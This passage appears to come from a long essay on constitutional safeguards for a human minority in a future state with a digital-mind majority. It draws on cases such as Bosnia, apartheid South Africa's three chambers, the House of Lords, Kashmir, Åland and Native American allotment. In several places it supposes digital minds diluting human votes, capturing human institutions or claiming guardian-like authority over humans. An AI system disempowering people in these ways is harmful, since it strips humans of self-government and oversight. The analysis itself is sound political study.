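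A 2023 judgment went further and upheld voter Slaven Kovačević's complaint that the rules limited which candidates he could vote for. The court's Grand Chamber replaced that judgment in June 2025, ruling his case inadmissible. By then, more than fifteen years after Sejdić and Finci won, Bosnia had not ended the exclusion. An amendment needs the approval of the House of Peoples, whose members owe their seats to those rules.

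A human chamber would face the same problem with people who do not fit its categories. It would have to decide whether an emulation of a former voter, or a person whose brain was half electronic, could stand for election. Its current members would have an interest in keeping the answer they preferred.

### South Africa's three chambers

South Africa's 1983 constitution shows how a government can set up separate chambers and still control the outcome. It created a chamber of 178 members for white people, one of 85 for Coloured people (the apartheid government's term for people of mixed ancestry) and one of 45 for Indians. Black South Africans, the majority of the population, got no chamber, and the government told them to seek political rights in the "homelands" it had assigned to them.

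Each chamber legislated on its group's "own affairs", such as schools and housing, and all three considered "general affairs", such as defence and policing. The state president decided which category a matter belonged to. If the chambers disagreed on a general bill, he could send it to the President's Council, whose approval counted as Parliament's. Of the council's 60 members, the white chamber elected 20, the Coloured chamber 10 and the Indian chamber 5. The president appointed the other 25, including some nominated by opposition parties.

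In 1986 the Coloured and Indian chambers refused to pass two bills that extended the powers of the security forces, but the council approved them. Most Coloured and Indian voters had seen little point in the new chambers from the beginning. Only about 30% of registered Coloured voters and 20% of Indian ones voted in the 1984 elections.

The chambers had more leverage when the council could not override their refusal. In the late 1980s President P. W. Botha wanted to postpone the next white election, which required a constitutional amendment passed by a majority in each chamber. The party that controlled the Coloured chamber would not agree unless he repealed the Group Areas Act, which segregated housing by race. Botha refused, and the election went ahead in 1989. The chamber had blocked the postponement but had not won any concessions for Coloured people.

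### How the House of Lords lost its veto

Britain's upper house, the House of Lords, could reject any bill until 1911, although no statute gave it that power. Its hereditary members overwhelmingly opposed the Liberal government that won a landslide in 1906. Evans (2024), in *Two Houses go to war*, counts 479 Conservatives and Liberal Unionists and 88 Liberals among the 602 members. The peers blocked the government's education and licensing bills, and in 1909 they rejected its budget, breaking a convention that had gone unchallenged for at least 250 years.

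The Liberal coalition kept its majority in the elected House of Commons in both general elections of 1910. The government could then credibly threaten to have the king create enough new Liberal peers to pass the reform. If the peers rejected the reform, they would lose control of their own house as well as their veto. They passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114.

The Parliament Act 1911 let the House of Lords delay tax and spending bills by only a month, and most other bills by about two years. The Lords kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years.

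In 1947 a Labour government proposed cutting the Lords' two-year delay to one year, mainly to get a bill nationalising the steel industry past them. The peers rejected the change three times. The government held an extra session of under six weeks to meet the conditions of the 1911 Act sooner, then used that Act to pass the change in 1949 without the Lords' consent. The House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005) reports that several prominent lawyers argued that the 1911 Act had delegated a power to the Commons and the monarch, and that delegates cannot enlarge their own powers. Opponents of a hunting ban later tested this argument in court, because the Commons had used the shorter delay to pass the ban. All 14 judges who heard the case upheld the 1949 Act.

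Lord Donaldson, a former judge and one of the critics, had pointed out a further danger. If the Commons could use the 1911 procedure to amend the 1911 Act, it could delete the exception that stops it from using the procedure to extend its own life, and then pass the extension. Several of the judges in the hunting case thought the courts would not allow that, but a human chamber would be unwise to rely on courts run by digital minds to protect it in the same way.

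The Lords can still delay an ordinary government bill for at least 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). The Commons has used this procedure to override them only seven times since 1911. Evans attributes this partly to the threat of being overridden, since peers who know they will eventually lose often give way early. But delay does win some concessions, as in 1949, when the government agreed not to appoint the new steel corporation until after the next election.

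A recent bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales shows how much delay can matter when opinion is divided. The Commons backed it twice, by 55 votes and then by 23. Members of the Lords tabled over 1,200 amendments, and the Institute for Government records that the bill ran out of time after 14 days in committee. An almost identical bill came back to the Commons in September 2026, and some supporters hoped to use the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again, according to ABC News' *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (2026). But MPs rejected the bill, PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill* (2026) reported. Support had already been shrinking, so the delay may not have decided the outcome, but it gave MPs time to change their minds.

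A suspensory veto would be much less useful to humans facing a fast-growing digital electorate. In the earlier example of a digital electorate that doubles each year, a one-year delay from year 3 would let the digital share rise from a half to two-thirds, so the bill would come back with more support.

### Designing a human chamber

The designers must choose how many subjects the veto covers. A veto over everything gives humans a lot to bargain with, including ways to retaliate against drift, but it also lets them stop the whole state. A short list, perhaps human pensions, property and limits on copying, would do less damage but give humans less to bargain with.

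Vetoes can seriously hinder everyone else. Tsebelis points to the European Union, where governments had normally decided unanimously. Once the Single European Act of 1987 allowed decisions by a qualified majority, governments passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Minds running a thousand times faster than humans would find obstruction even harder to bear. A week's debate in the human chamber would last about 19 years for them, and they would soon want an emergency procedure that bypassed the chamber.

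However, vetoes force bargaining when delay would hurt both sides. The constitution could try to create that situation, for example by having the law that funds the digital government and the law that protects human incomes expire on the same day, with both chambers needed to renew them. Cyprus shows what may happen if neither side gives in, so payments to humans should probably continue at their full real value during a deadlock. But then humans would have less reason to settle, and the digital side might demand the same security for its own budget.

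Somebody also has to settle disputes about what the veto covers. A president chosen by the majority will favour the majority, as in South Africa. Cyprus could recruit a foreign judge who belonged to neither community, but it would be hard to find anyone equally neutral between humans and digital minds. A court with equal numbers from each side would avoid an automatic digital majority, but it could deadlock.

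The humans would need to control their chamber's membership, or a digital majority could create friendly members or widen the definition of a human. They would also need some independence of mind. Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" when, given its preferences, requiring its consent adds no further constraint. If digital minds persuaded the human chamber to want a policy of 9, it would keep its veto but never use it. Moravec raised the same worry about companies steering voters, and membership rules would not prevent such persuasion.

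Finally, any law that reduces the chamber's powers, changes its membership or abolishes it should require the chamber's consent. The clause that sets this requirement must be protected in the same way. Otherwise a digital majority could repeal the clause by ordinary law and then abolish the chamber.

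## What does a federal unit add to a chamber?

A chamber can stop the other side from passing laws, but it cannot run anything itself. If inflation eroded human pensions and the digital chamber refused to raise them, a human chamber could only retaliate by blocking something else. A human federal unit could top up the pensions from its own taxes. It could also pass laws on the matters the constitution gave it and hire officials and police to apply them. It could keep its own records of births, land and residents, which matters because whoever keeps the only list of humans decides in practice who is on it.

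A unit also has a government that can organise resistance. Delegates can walk out of a chamber, as they do in Bosnia, but a regional government can tell thousands of officials not to cooperate. The US Supreme Court has held since the 1990s that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out federal programmes, so the federal government has to persuade the states, pay them or use its own officials. Such a refusal would hinder a digital government less, since it could copy as many officials as it had hardware to run.

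Some regions have gone as far as fighting. In 1990 the Yugoslav army tried to disarm the territorial defence force of Slovenia, one of the country's six republics. Slovenia's government held on to some of the weapons, declared independence the following June and fought the army for ten days before it withdrew. (It helped that Serbia's leaders did not much mind losing Slovenia.)

Regions differ greatly in how much money they control. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) reports that regional and local governments received 52% of all government revenue in Canada in 1997, but only 6% in Belgium. Transfers from other governments made up 40% of subnational revenue in India in 1995 and 23% in Switzerland. A human unit that depended on transfers would struggle to fund itself if a digital centre stopped paying. But regions with their own revenue may still leave a federation.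 In the same figures, Yugoslavia's regional and local governments had the highest share of government revenue, 78% in 1990, the year before the country began to break up.

Filippov and colleagues also ask why a federation's units must be places, when they could be groups defined by occupation, ethnicity or language. A human unit could include all humans wherever they lived, with its own schools, courts and taxes. Cyprus's communal chambers worked a little like this. Such a unit would spare people from moving, but its scattered population would be harder to police and defend, and would rely on the surrounding digital units for power and water.

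### Why federations hold

Filippov and colleagues write that constitutional clauses "cannot guarantee their own enforcement". The people with power have to find it in their interest to obey them. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (De Figueiredo, 2005) makes the same point about the centre and the states, which each need a reason to meet their obligations. Political scientists disagree about where those reasons come from.

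William Riker, who wrote the classic modern study of federations in 1964, saw them as bargains. *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, 2007) summarises his view that a strong state and a weak one unite when both fear some outside power more than each other, and when the strong one is not quite strong enough to intimidate the weak one into submission. Later scholars have disputed whether a military threat is necessary. The more general idea is that the bargain lasts while each side needs the other.

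Under this theory, humans would negotiate as the strong side and then live under the agreement as the weak one. At the start they would own the land, the power stations and the chip factories. Ten years later the digital units might no longer need humans to supply any of these. A hostile neighbouring digital state could keep the federation together for longer, but only if the human unit contributed something to the common defence.

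In Weingast's (1997) model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, officials respect limits on their power when citizens will resist a breach together, because respecting the limits is then in the officials' interest. To resist together, citizens have to agree on what counts as a breach, which is difficult when they are in different situations and a breach hurts only some of them.

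Suppose the federal government wants to take 3 units of energy from the human unit. It will back down only if the humans and a large digital unit both resist, and each would lose 1 by resisting. The humans should resist if they expect help, since they would lose 1 instead of 3, but resisting alone would only add to their losses. The digital unit would lose 1 by helping and save nothing today. It has a selfish reason to help only if abandoning the humans might expose it to the same treatment later. If the probability of that is *p*, and it too would lose 3, helping is worthwhile when 3*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above one-third. If the federal government offers the digital unit 1 of the 3 units of energy it takes from the humans, *p* must be above two-thirds.

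So humans would need digital neighbours who could imagine having their own property seized next. Perhaps the most likely are slow-running emulations and older AI systems being replaced by newer ones, because a rule against seizing property from unproductive minds would protect them too. A digital unit full of the newest systems would have less reason to fear seizure and would gain more from a share of the proceeds.

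Clear rules would help, such as "No federal police may enter the human unit without its consent", because everyone could see when someone broke them. A vaguer rule like "No unreasonable burdens on humans" could lead to arguments about what is reasonable, and the digital units could stay out of those arguments.

Jenna Bednar, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that any one safeguard is enough. In *Constituting the Robust Federation*, Bednar (2008) argues that imperfect safeguards can make up for one another's weaknesses. These include divided power at the centre, courts, political parties that operate at both levels of government, and retaliation by one government against another. In *The Safeguards of Federalism*, Bednar (2008) explains that retaliation is burdensome, so governments rarely use it against small breaches, and that threats can escalate quickly.

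In *A Political Theory of Federalism*, Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999) think that judges alone probably cannot hold a federation together, because judges who depend on other national institutions will look like agents of the national government. They would first divide power within the national government, so that it is hard to form and sustain a majority for encroaching on the regions' authority. They also want something, most likely courts, to stop the regions from breaking the federal agreement. A human unit would have to keep to that agreement too.

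Overlapping safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one breach in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same breach 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If copies of one digital mind staff all three, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as 20%. A human unit would therefore benefit from having judges, auditors and party officials with different origins, some of them human. That might be hard to arrange if one company's systems were much better at the work than anyone else's.

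Bednar's last safeguard is the public. With experience, people in a federation may come to agree on what counts as a serious breach and turn against whichever government commits one, even when they disagree about policy. This is close to Weingast's condition, except that Bednar expects the agreement to develop over time, so it can't be assumed at the founding. A population of digital minds that doubles every year might be mostly newcomers without that experience, although their designers could train them to respect the boundaries.

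She has also argued that federalism could reduce polarisation if citizens keep "multiple, overlapping identities instead of purely partisan ones", according to the Ford School's account of a talk she gave at a political summit. This is a problem for a human unit, because its border would coincide with the most important division, the one between humans and digital minds. A federation would be easier to hold together if emulations had human relatives across the border than if the two groups never met.

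### Autonomies that the centre revoked

Eritrea, a former Italian colony, entered a federation with Ethiopia in 1952 under a United Nations resolution. It had its own constitution, elected assembly and police. But Emperor Haile Selassie's government also served as the federal government. Over the next ten years his officials and their local allies silenced newspapers and parties and replaced the Eritrean flag with Ethiopia's. In November 1962 the assembly, under heavy pressure, accepted the end of the federation, though accounts differ on whether its members voted.

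The UN's commissioner for Eritrea had concluded that the General Assembly could take the matter up if anyone violated the arrangement, but the assembly did nothing when that happened. Eritrean rebels had already begun fighting in 1961, and Eritrea formally became independent in 1993 after a thirty-year war.

Kosovo lost autonomy in 1989 even though its legal safeguards looked better. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution left it a province of Serbia, but gave it an assembly, courts, police and its own seat in the country's collective presidency. Serbia needed the consent of Kosovo's assembly to reduce the province's autonomy. The assembly consented in March 1989, with tanks and police outside the building. Before the vote, Kosovo's miners had gone on strike and Slovenian politicians had supported them, but the federal presidency responded by imposing emergency measures on Kosovo.

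Serbia kept Kosovo's seat in the Yugoslav presidency but put an ally in it, and by 1991 Serbia's leaders could usually count on four of the eight votes. A digital majority could likewise gain a human unit's federal votes by capturing the unit's government, which might suit it better than abolishing the unit. Kosovo's Albanians got outside help only in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia during a war in the province.

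In Jammu and Kashmir, India's central government supplied the region's consent itself. Article 370 of India's constitution limited Parliament's power to make laws for the state. Ending the article required a recommendation from the state's Constituent Assembly, which had dissolved in the 1950s. In August 2019, a presidential order changed "Constituent Assembly" to "Legislative Assembly" in that requirement, as Supreme Court Observer's *Abrogation of Article 370* explains. Parliament was then exercising the state legislature's powers under President's Rule, a form of emergency government, and a few hours later its upper house recommended ending Article 370.

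The president acted on the recommendation the next day, and Parliament then split the state into two "union territories", which have less autonomy than states. Kashmir lost its own constitution and its protections on land ownership, according to DW's *India* (2023). Regional parties that governed two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, voted for the change despite the precedent it could set. They did not think their own states would be next, which is the problem in Weingast's model.

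The Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2023. Its five judges agreed that the government had been wrong to change the words, because an interpretation clause cannot be used to bypass the procedure for an amendment. But they held that Article 370 was temporary and that the president had not needed the recommendation, so the mistake did not affect the result. The petitioners had argued that Article 370 became permanent when the only body able to recommend ending it dissolved. Chief Justice Chandrachud replied that this would freeze Kashmir's integration with India, contrary to the purpose of the rule.

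The court did not decide whether Parliament can turn a whole state into union territories, because the government's lawyer had promised to restore Kashmir's statehood. It told the government to keep that promise as soon as possible. Three years later, the government still has not done so. In September 2026 the region's assembly called for immediate restoration, with no votes against after members of India's ruling party walked out, according to Wani's *J&K Assembly passes resolution seeking immediate restoration of full statehood* (2026). Home Minister Amit Shah repeated the promise on 30 November, but said statehood would return only when conditions were "conducive", according to The Hitavada's *Centre committed to restoring J&K’s Statehood* (2026). On 5 December another minister said the timing and process were still under consideration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *J&K Statehood Restoration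 Under Review, Union Minister Targets INDIA Bloc* (2026).

In *'Where has our state gone?'*, Wani (2026) quotes the region's chief minister, Omar Abdullah, complaining that every militant attack becomes a reason to delay statehood, although his government has no control over the police. Losing statehood also put the region's federal votes at risk. Shah said that its legislators could not vote in the next presidential election unless Parliament amended the constitution, because the relevant provision still refers to a state.

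In all three cases the central government treated consent as a formality. It pressured the regional body in Eritrea, surrounded it in Kosovo and gave consent in its place in Kashmir. A rule that nobody may abolish the human unit without its consent would therefore need further rules. Nobody should be able to give that consent while the unit is under emergency rule or federal forces are in its capital, and the constitution should state what happens if the consenting body no longer exists.

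### Autonomies that lasted

Åland is a group of islands in the Baltic Sea with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. It belongs to Finland, but after Finland became independent in 1917 the islanders wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language, land ownership and self-government. The League would supervise, and the islanders could send it complaints through the Finnish government.

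Åland's autonomy continued after the League dissolved in 1946. Finland can change the Autonomy Act only if its own parliament approves the change under the procedure for constitutional amendments and Åland's parliament consents by a two-thirds majority. Finland has replaced the act twice, in 1951 and 1991, and both times Åland agreed and gained powers. Åland can therefore object effectively on its own behalf, and Sweden would notice if Finland ignored it.

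Finland also has few reasons to want the autonomy gone. The islands are small and do not threaten to leave, and the party of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority on the mainland has often been in government. Riker's theory does not explain Åland's autonomy very well, since Finland hardly needs the islands. The autonomy seems to have survived partly because it gives Finland so little trouble. This is mildly encouraging for humans, provided that their unit does not contain something the digital units want.

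Italy took South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking area, from Austria after the First World War. In a 1946 agreement with Austria, attached to Italy's peace treaty, Italy promised the German speakers self-government. But in 1948 it put South Tyrol into one region with the larger, Italian-speaking province of Trentino and gave most of the powers to the region. German speakers were a minority there, so although the region was autonomous, they could not control it.

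Austria was much weaker than Italy, but the treaty gave it a right to complain. In 1960 it took the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which urged the two countries to negotiate. Militants in South Tyrol were also blowing up electricity pylons, which made the existing arrangement harder to maintain. The two governments agreed on a package of measures in 1969. A new statute in 1972 moved most of the region's powers to its two provinces, and Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992, after Italy had carried out the package.

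A guarantor needs a way to penalize a breach as well as the legal right to object to it. The UN had that right over Eritrea and did not use it. Britain's treaty over Hong Kong gave it a similar right, which had little effect. Outside support does not always help either. Pakistan has fought wars with India over Kashmir, and its interest has given Indian governments a reason to hold the region more tightly. Austria, by contrast, was persistent over South Tyrol, stayed friendly enough for Italy to negotiate with, and did not ask for the land back.

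Five cases are too few to separate the effects of guarantors, small size and democratic government. Statistical studies of autonomy compare more cases. Åland and South Tyrol also had neighbouring states whose people shared their language. A human unit would have a natural guarantor only if humans still governed a state outside the federation and that state could put pressure on the digital majority.

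### Diluting the human vote

The centre can make a human unit irrelevant in federal politics without reducing its powers, by admitting new digital units. Suppose every unit has one vote in a federal council. If one of 10 units is human, humans have 10% of the votes. If the centre then admits 90 more digital units, humans have 1%.

One unit in ten could block little even at the start, so suppose humans negotiate four of the original ten. If those four units vote together, they can block any measure that needs two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes.

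| Total units | Share of one human unit | Share of four human units | Can four block a two-thirds vote? | Can four block a three-quarters vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 8.3% | 33.3% | No | Yes |
| 16 | 6.3% | 25% | No | No |
| 50 | 2% | 8% | No | No |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | No | No |

Two new digital units are enough to end the first veto, and six are enough to end both. In general, *h* human units can block a measure that needs a share *t* of the votes only while the total number of units is below *h* / (1 − *t*). That limit is three times the number of human units under a two-thirds rule and four times under a three-quarters rule.

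A federal unit's share of the votes in a chamber can shrink as new units join, even if the constitution entrenches equal representation. The US constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Yet each of the thirteen original states had 2 of 26 senators (7.7%) once all thirteen had joined, and now has 2 of 100 (2%).

Creating new units is often easy. In the US, Congress can admit a new state by an ordinary act, although it needs an existing state's consent to form one from that state's territory. India's Parliament can divide a state without the consent of the state's legislature, but must first ask for its views. Nigeria had three regions at independence in 1960 and has had 36 states since 1996. Its military government created the first twelve states in May 1967, splitting the Eastern Region into three just before the region's leaders declared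 independence as Biafra.

Digital minds might have good reasons to ask for more units. By year 10 of the earlier example, nine digital units would contain an average of about 114 billion minds each, and many residents could fairly say that such a unit did not represent them. A veto over every new unit would let humans keep most of the population badly represented. It would be better to fix the human share of federal votes on certain subjects, such as changes to the human unit's powers, and let the digital side divide itself as it liked. A fixed share of 40% would block a two-thirds vote even with a thousand digital units.

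Digital minds could also dilute human votes inside the human unit. Federations usually let citizens move freely, and a digital mind could move in as fast as its files could be copied. Åland lets only people with "right of domicile" vote in its own elections and buy land freely. Newcomers can get this right after five years if they are Finnish citizens and speak adequate Swedish. Digital minds could easily learn the language and wait five years. A single data centre might then contain more voters than all the unit's towns, so the unit would need to decide who can vote in its elections before it allowed any data centres.

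## How did Native American nations lose land and self-government that treaties had guaranteed?

A territory can offer its people more than a federal unit does. Its people may own the land in common, keep outsiders off it and deal with the larger state by treaty. Many Native American nations had arrangements like this with the United States. They held about 138 million acres in 1887 but only 48 million by 1934. Most of this loss came in peacetime, under laws that supporters said would help Native Americans.

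### Wards and a guardian

The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871. Typically, a nation gave up most of its territory and the United States promised to protect the rest as a reservation. The United States soon broke these promises. Chief Justice John Marshall observed in 1831 that the Cherokee had yielded their land through successive treaties, each containing "a solemn guarantee of the residue".

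Marshall wrote this in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*. The Cherokee had asked the Court to block Georgia laws that, they said, would destroy them as a political society and seize their land. Marshall agreed that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself, but held that they had no right to sue in that court because they were not a *foreign* state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship with the United States to a ward's with a guardian. He also doubted that judges should try to restrain Georgia's legislature and its use of physical force.

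A year later, in a case that a missionary brought, the Court did rule that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the ruling made little difference. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the homeland, and the Senate ratified it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

Marshall's phrase could support tribal self-government, because "nations" kept their own governments and laws without needing anyone's permission, or federal control, because "dependent" nations had a guardian with authority over them. Over the next seventy years Congress and the courts relied more and more on the guardian's authority. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, though it left the existing ones in force. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld a federal criminal law for reservations. It reasoned that the tribes were weak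 and helpless, largely because of how the federal government had dealt with them, and that from this "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". The Court repeated this passage in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903).

On this reasoning, the government gained authority over the tribes by weakening them. A digital majority that saw humans as slow and helpless could claim authority over them in the same way, and might sincerely believe it was protecting them.

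### The three-quarters rule

The 1867 *Treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche*, signed at Medicine Lodge Creek in Kansas, set aside a reservation in present-day Oklahoma for the tribes' "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The Apache joined them under a separate treaty. No later treaty giving up any of the common land would be valid unless at least three-quarters of the tribes' adult men living there signed it. On paper, this gave the tribes a strong veto that settlers could not dilute, however many arrived.

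The rest of the treaty left the tribes in a weaker position. Their yearly supplies and a $25,000 payment would end after thirty years. Another article let the United States pass laws on property sales and inheritance, and on anything connected with the government of the Indians on the reservation. The tribes could also no longer fight after the US Army defeated them in 1875. Of the four powers a separate power base needs, they had a say over their own land but no secure revenue and no armed force.

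In 1892 a federal commission under David Jerome came to buy the land that would be left over once each tribal member had received a plot. All three tribes opposed selling. Jerome reminded them that their payments would soon run out, told them to expect a bleak future if they refused, and left with 456 signatures for the sale.

The federal agent on the reservation, who was promised land in the agreement, certified that the reservation had 562 adult men, which meant 81% had signed. But in 1899 the Secretary of the Interior told the Senate that a payment roll from early 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, or 725 over 18. The signers made up 71% of the first group and 63% of the second, so Jerome had fallen short of three-quarters on either count.

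The tribes also said that the interpreters had lied to them. They had understood that they would get $2.50 an acre for the leftover land, but the agreement paid about $1. In October 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress not to ratify the agreement. Congress ratified it the following June, with some changes that it did not submit to the tribes. The ratification was in an amendment to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

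Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued. President McKinley opened the land to settlers while the appeal was pending, and they had been there for over a year when the Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in January 1903. The Court held that Congress had "plenary", or full, authority over the tribes and could override a treaty by passing a law. It did not decide whether enough men had signed or whether the interpreters had lied. The judges presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to look into its motives. They described the taking of about two million acres as "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property, and said the tribes could ask Congress to remedy any injury.

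Native American nations had no vote in Congress, since most of their members became US citizens only after the treaties were signed, many of them as late as 1924. In Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break its treaties with these nations. Senator Matthew Quay called the judgment "Dred Scott decision No. 2", after the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

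In Kashmir and Kosovo, governments sought at least the appearance of the region's consent. After *Lone Wolf*, Congress did not need even that. A stricter consent clause would not have saved the Kiowa, because Congress could have overridden a nine-tenths requirement as easily as a three-quarters one. The treaty was weak because the United States could cancel it by ordinary law, and its own courts decided whether that was allowed.

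When Congress ratified the agreement, it reserved 480,000 acres of grazing land for the tribes to use in common, but in 1906 it opened that land to settlers too. Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90% between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). The ruling also set off what the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains calls a "frenzy" of similar takings elsewhere. The Court has since become more willing to award tribes compensation, as it did for the Black Hills, but Congress can still override a treaty.

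### Dividing the common land

The Jerome agreement was part of a national policy of allotment, which meant dividing reservations into individual plots. The main law was the *Dawes Act (1887)*, which let the president divide any reservation he thought suitable for farming or grazing. The head of a family got 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. If people did not choose a plot within four years, a federal agent could choose one for them.

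The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time any sale was void, and the state could not tax the land. Afterwards the owner would get full title and could sell or mortgage the plot.

Any land left over was "surplus", and the formula left a great deal of it. A couple with three children got 280 acres, because the original act gave married women nothing. If 400 such families lived on a reservation of a million acres, their plots would take up 112,000 acres and the other 888,000 would be surplus. The act let the government buy this land for settlers only if the tribe agreed. The money went into the Treasury, where it earned 3% interest, and Congress, not the tribe, controlled its use for the tribe's "education and civilization".

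After *Lone Wolf*, Congress no longer needed tribal consent to sell surplus land, and it then weakened the protection for individual plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone officials judged "competent". In 1917 the Office of Indian Affairs decided to give full title, as far as the law allowed, to every able-bodied adult of less than half Indian ancestry.

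Owners with full title to their land had to pay property tax. Many had poor land and no money for tools, animals or seed, so they could not pay, and local governments sold their plots. Other owners signed English documents they could not read, and some white buyers kidnapped owners and forced them to sign.

*Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the amount of land that the government allotted at about 41 million acres. By the usual estimate, owners had lost some 27 million of those acres by 1934. Another 60 million or so acres went as surplus. (These figures add up to slightly less than the 90 million implied by the totals for 1887 and 1934, and estimates of the overall loss vary from about 80 to 90 million.)

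A permanent ban on selling individual plots would therefore have prevented less than a third of the loss. Most of the lost land was common land that no individual could sell. The federal government pressured tribes into selling it or took it without their agreement.

Native American nations lost much of their self-government along with their land. Under the Dawes Act, people who had received plots became subject to state law. The act at first exempted the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole, who had written constitutions and elected governments. In 1893 the president appointed a commission to negotiate with them, and Congress then passed laws to divide their land and dismantle their governments.

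### The heirs of a single plot

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment, extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, and let the government return unsold surplus land and buy land for tribes. It also encouraged tribes to adopt constitutions, though these needed the Interior Secretary's approval. Each tribe could vote on whether to come under the act, and most came under it. At first, officials counted people who did not vote as voting yes.

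The act stopped the losses but did not restore land that had passed to settlers. It also made permanent the reservations' patchwork of tribal land, plots with full title and plots still in trust. The owners of trust plots could now keep them, but this created a difficult problem for their heirs.

*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) explains how land held in trust came to have multiple owners. When an American dies without a will, the heirs usually become co-owners of the whole property. Normally they sell it and divide the money, or one heir takes out a mortgage and buys out the rest. Neither is possible when the land is in trust. Wills were rare, and the government did not permit them for trust land until 1913.

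Suppose that a plot of 160 acres earns $1,600 a year in rent and that each owner leaves four heirs.

| Generation | Co-owners | Each share, as acres | Each share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | 1 | 160 | $1,600 |
| Children | 4 | 40 | $400 |
| Grandchildren | 16 | 10 | $100 |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | 2.5 | $25 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 256 | 0.6 | $6.25 |

If each owner of a plot has *k* heirs, it will have *k*ⁿ co-owners after *n* generations. After four generations, two heirs per owner would produce 16 co-owners, and four would produce 256. With 256 co-owners, nobody has much reason to look after the plot, since anyone who builds a barn on it must share the benefit with 255 others, any of whom might object.

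The number of owners varies widely among real plots. Dippel and colleagues report an average of 13 claimants per plot today. They also cite a 40-acre tract on the Sisseton-Wahpeton reservation that had 439 owners in 1987. A third of them received less than five cents a year, and the largest owner got $82.85.

### Measuring the effects

In the 2024 version of their study, Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare neighbouring trust plots and full-title plots. The full-title plots were 13% more likely to have buildings on them and had 35% more land under cultivation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023) puts the sample at about 91,000 parcels.

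Across all reservations, officials did give full title to the owners of better land, which might explain the gap. But within areas of two miles by two, the 2020 version found no measurable difference in soil, height or ruggedness between plots with and without full title. Dippel and colleagues also checked whether officials had favoured better farmers. People born later tended to receive their plots later, so fewer of them had full title when the process stopped in 1934, and the result held up when the researchers used this difference in timing. They attribute the gap to banks' refusal to lend against land they cannot seize, the difficulty of joining small plots into bigger farms, and the large number of co-owners.

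The study measures how people use the land, whoever now owns it, so its findings are not necessarily an argument against making land inalienable. Many full-title plots have non-Native owners, while the trust plots have earned less but still belong to the descendants of the people who received them. The 2020 version also found that people used land that a tribe owned in common more than individual trust plots but less than full-title plots, though this comparison is weaker because the tribal land differed in other ways. A group that wants to keep its territory may therefore do better to own the land as a group than to give each member a plot that nobody can sell.

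Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020), in *Land Quality, Land Rights, and Indigenous Poverty*, studied whole reservations. Good farmland should have made a reservation richer, but it also attracted allotment, which left a mix of restricted and split titles. They argue that this reduced incomes for generations. Akee (2020), in *Land Titles and Dispossession*, found that allotment moved many people from farming for themselves to wage work, although its supporters had promised the opposite.

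Allotment probably also increased child deaths. In *The impact of US assimilation and allotment policy on American Indian mortality*, Miller, Shane and Snipp (2025) used the 1910 census, which recorded when Native Americans had received their plots and how many of each woman's children had died. They compared women of the same age and tribe who had received plots at different times. A woman who got her plot at 18, for example, had lived under the policy longer than one who got hers at 35. They conclude that allotment raised the share of children who died by a little more than 15%.

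Women who were allotted land at 35 had already lost 37% of their children on average, according to the 2024 working paper by Miller, Shane and Snipp, *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*. Being 17 years younger at allotment added about 6 percentage points to the share of children a woman lost, equal to half the gap in child mortality between Native American and other American families in 1900.

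A second test compared the number of people in each age group in 1900 and 1910, for tribes that had and had not gone through allotment between those years. It suggests that deaths among the young rose by nearly a third. This result is less certain, because there are no good figures from before 1900 to show whether the two groups of tribes were already following different trends. Some people may also have dropped out of the count because census-takers no longer recorded them as Indian. The first test has fewer of these problems, and its result agrees with an older study by Hacker and Haines, *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, which found child mortality about 20% higher in allotted households.

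Miller and colleagues cannot say exactly how allotment killed people. The estimated effects are larger for people of mixed ancestry, who usually got full title sooner and so could lose their land sooner. This suggests that losing land was a cause, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

### Reformers and settlers

The reformers who campaigned for allotment called themselves "Friends of the Indian". They were mostly eastern Christians, and few had ever visited a reservation. They believed that common ownership kept Native Americans poor and that settlers would eventually overrun any land without individual owners. They saw private title as the last chance for Native Americans to keep some of their land.

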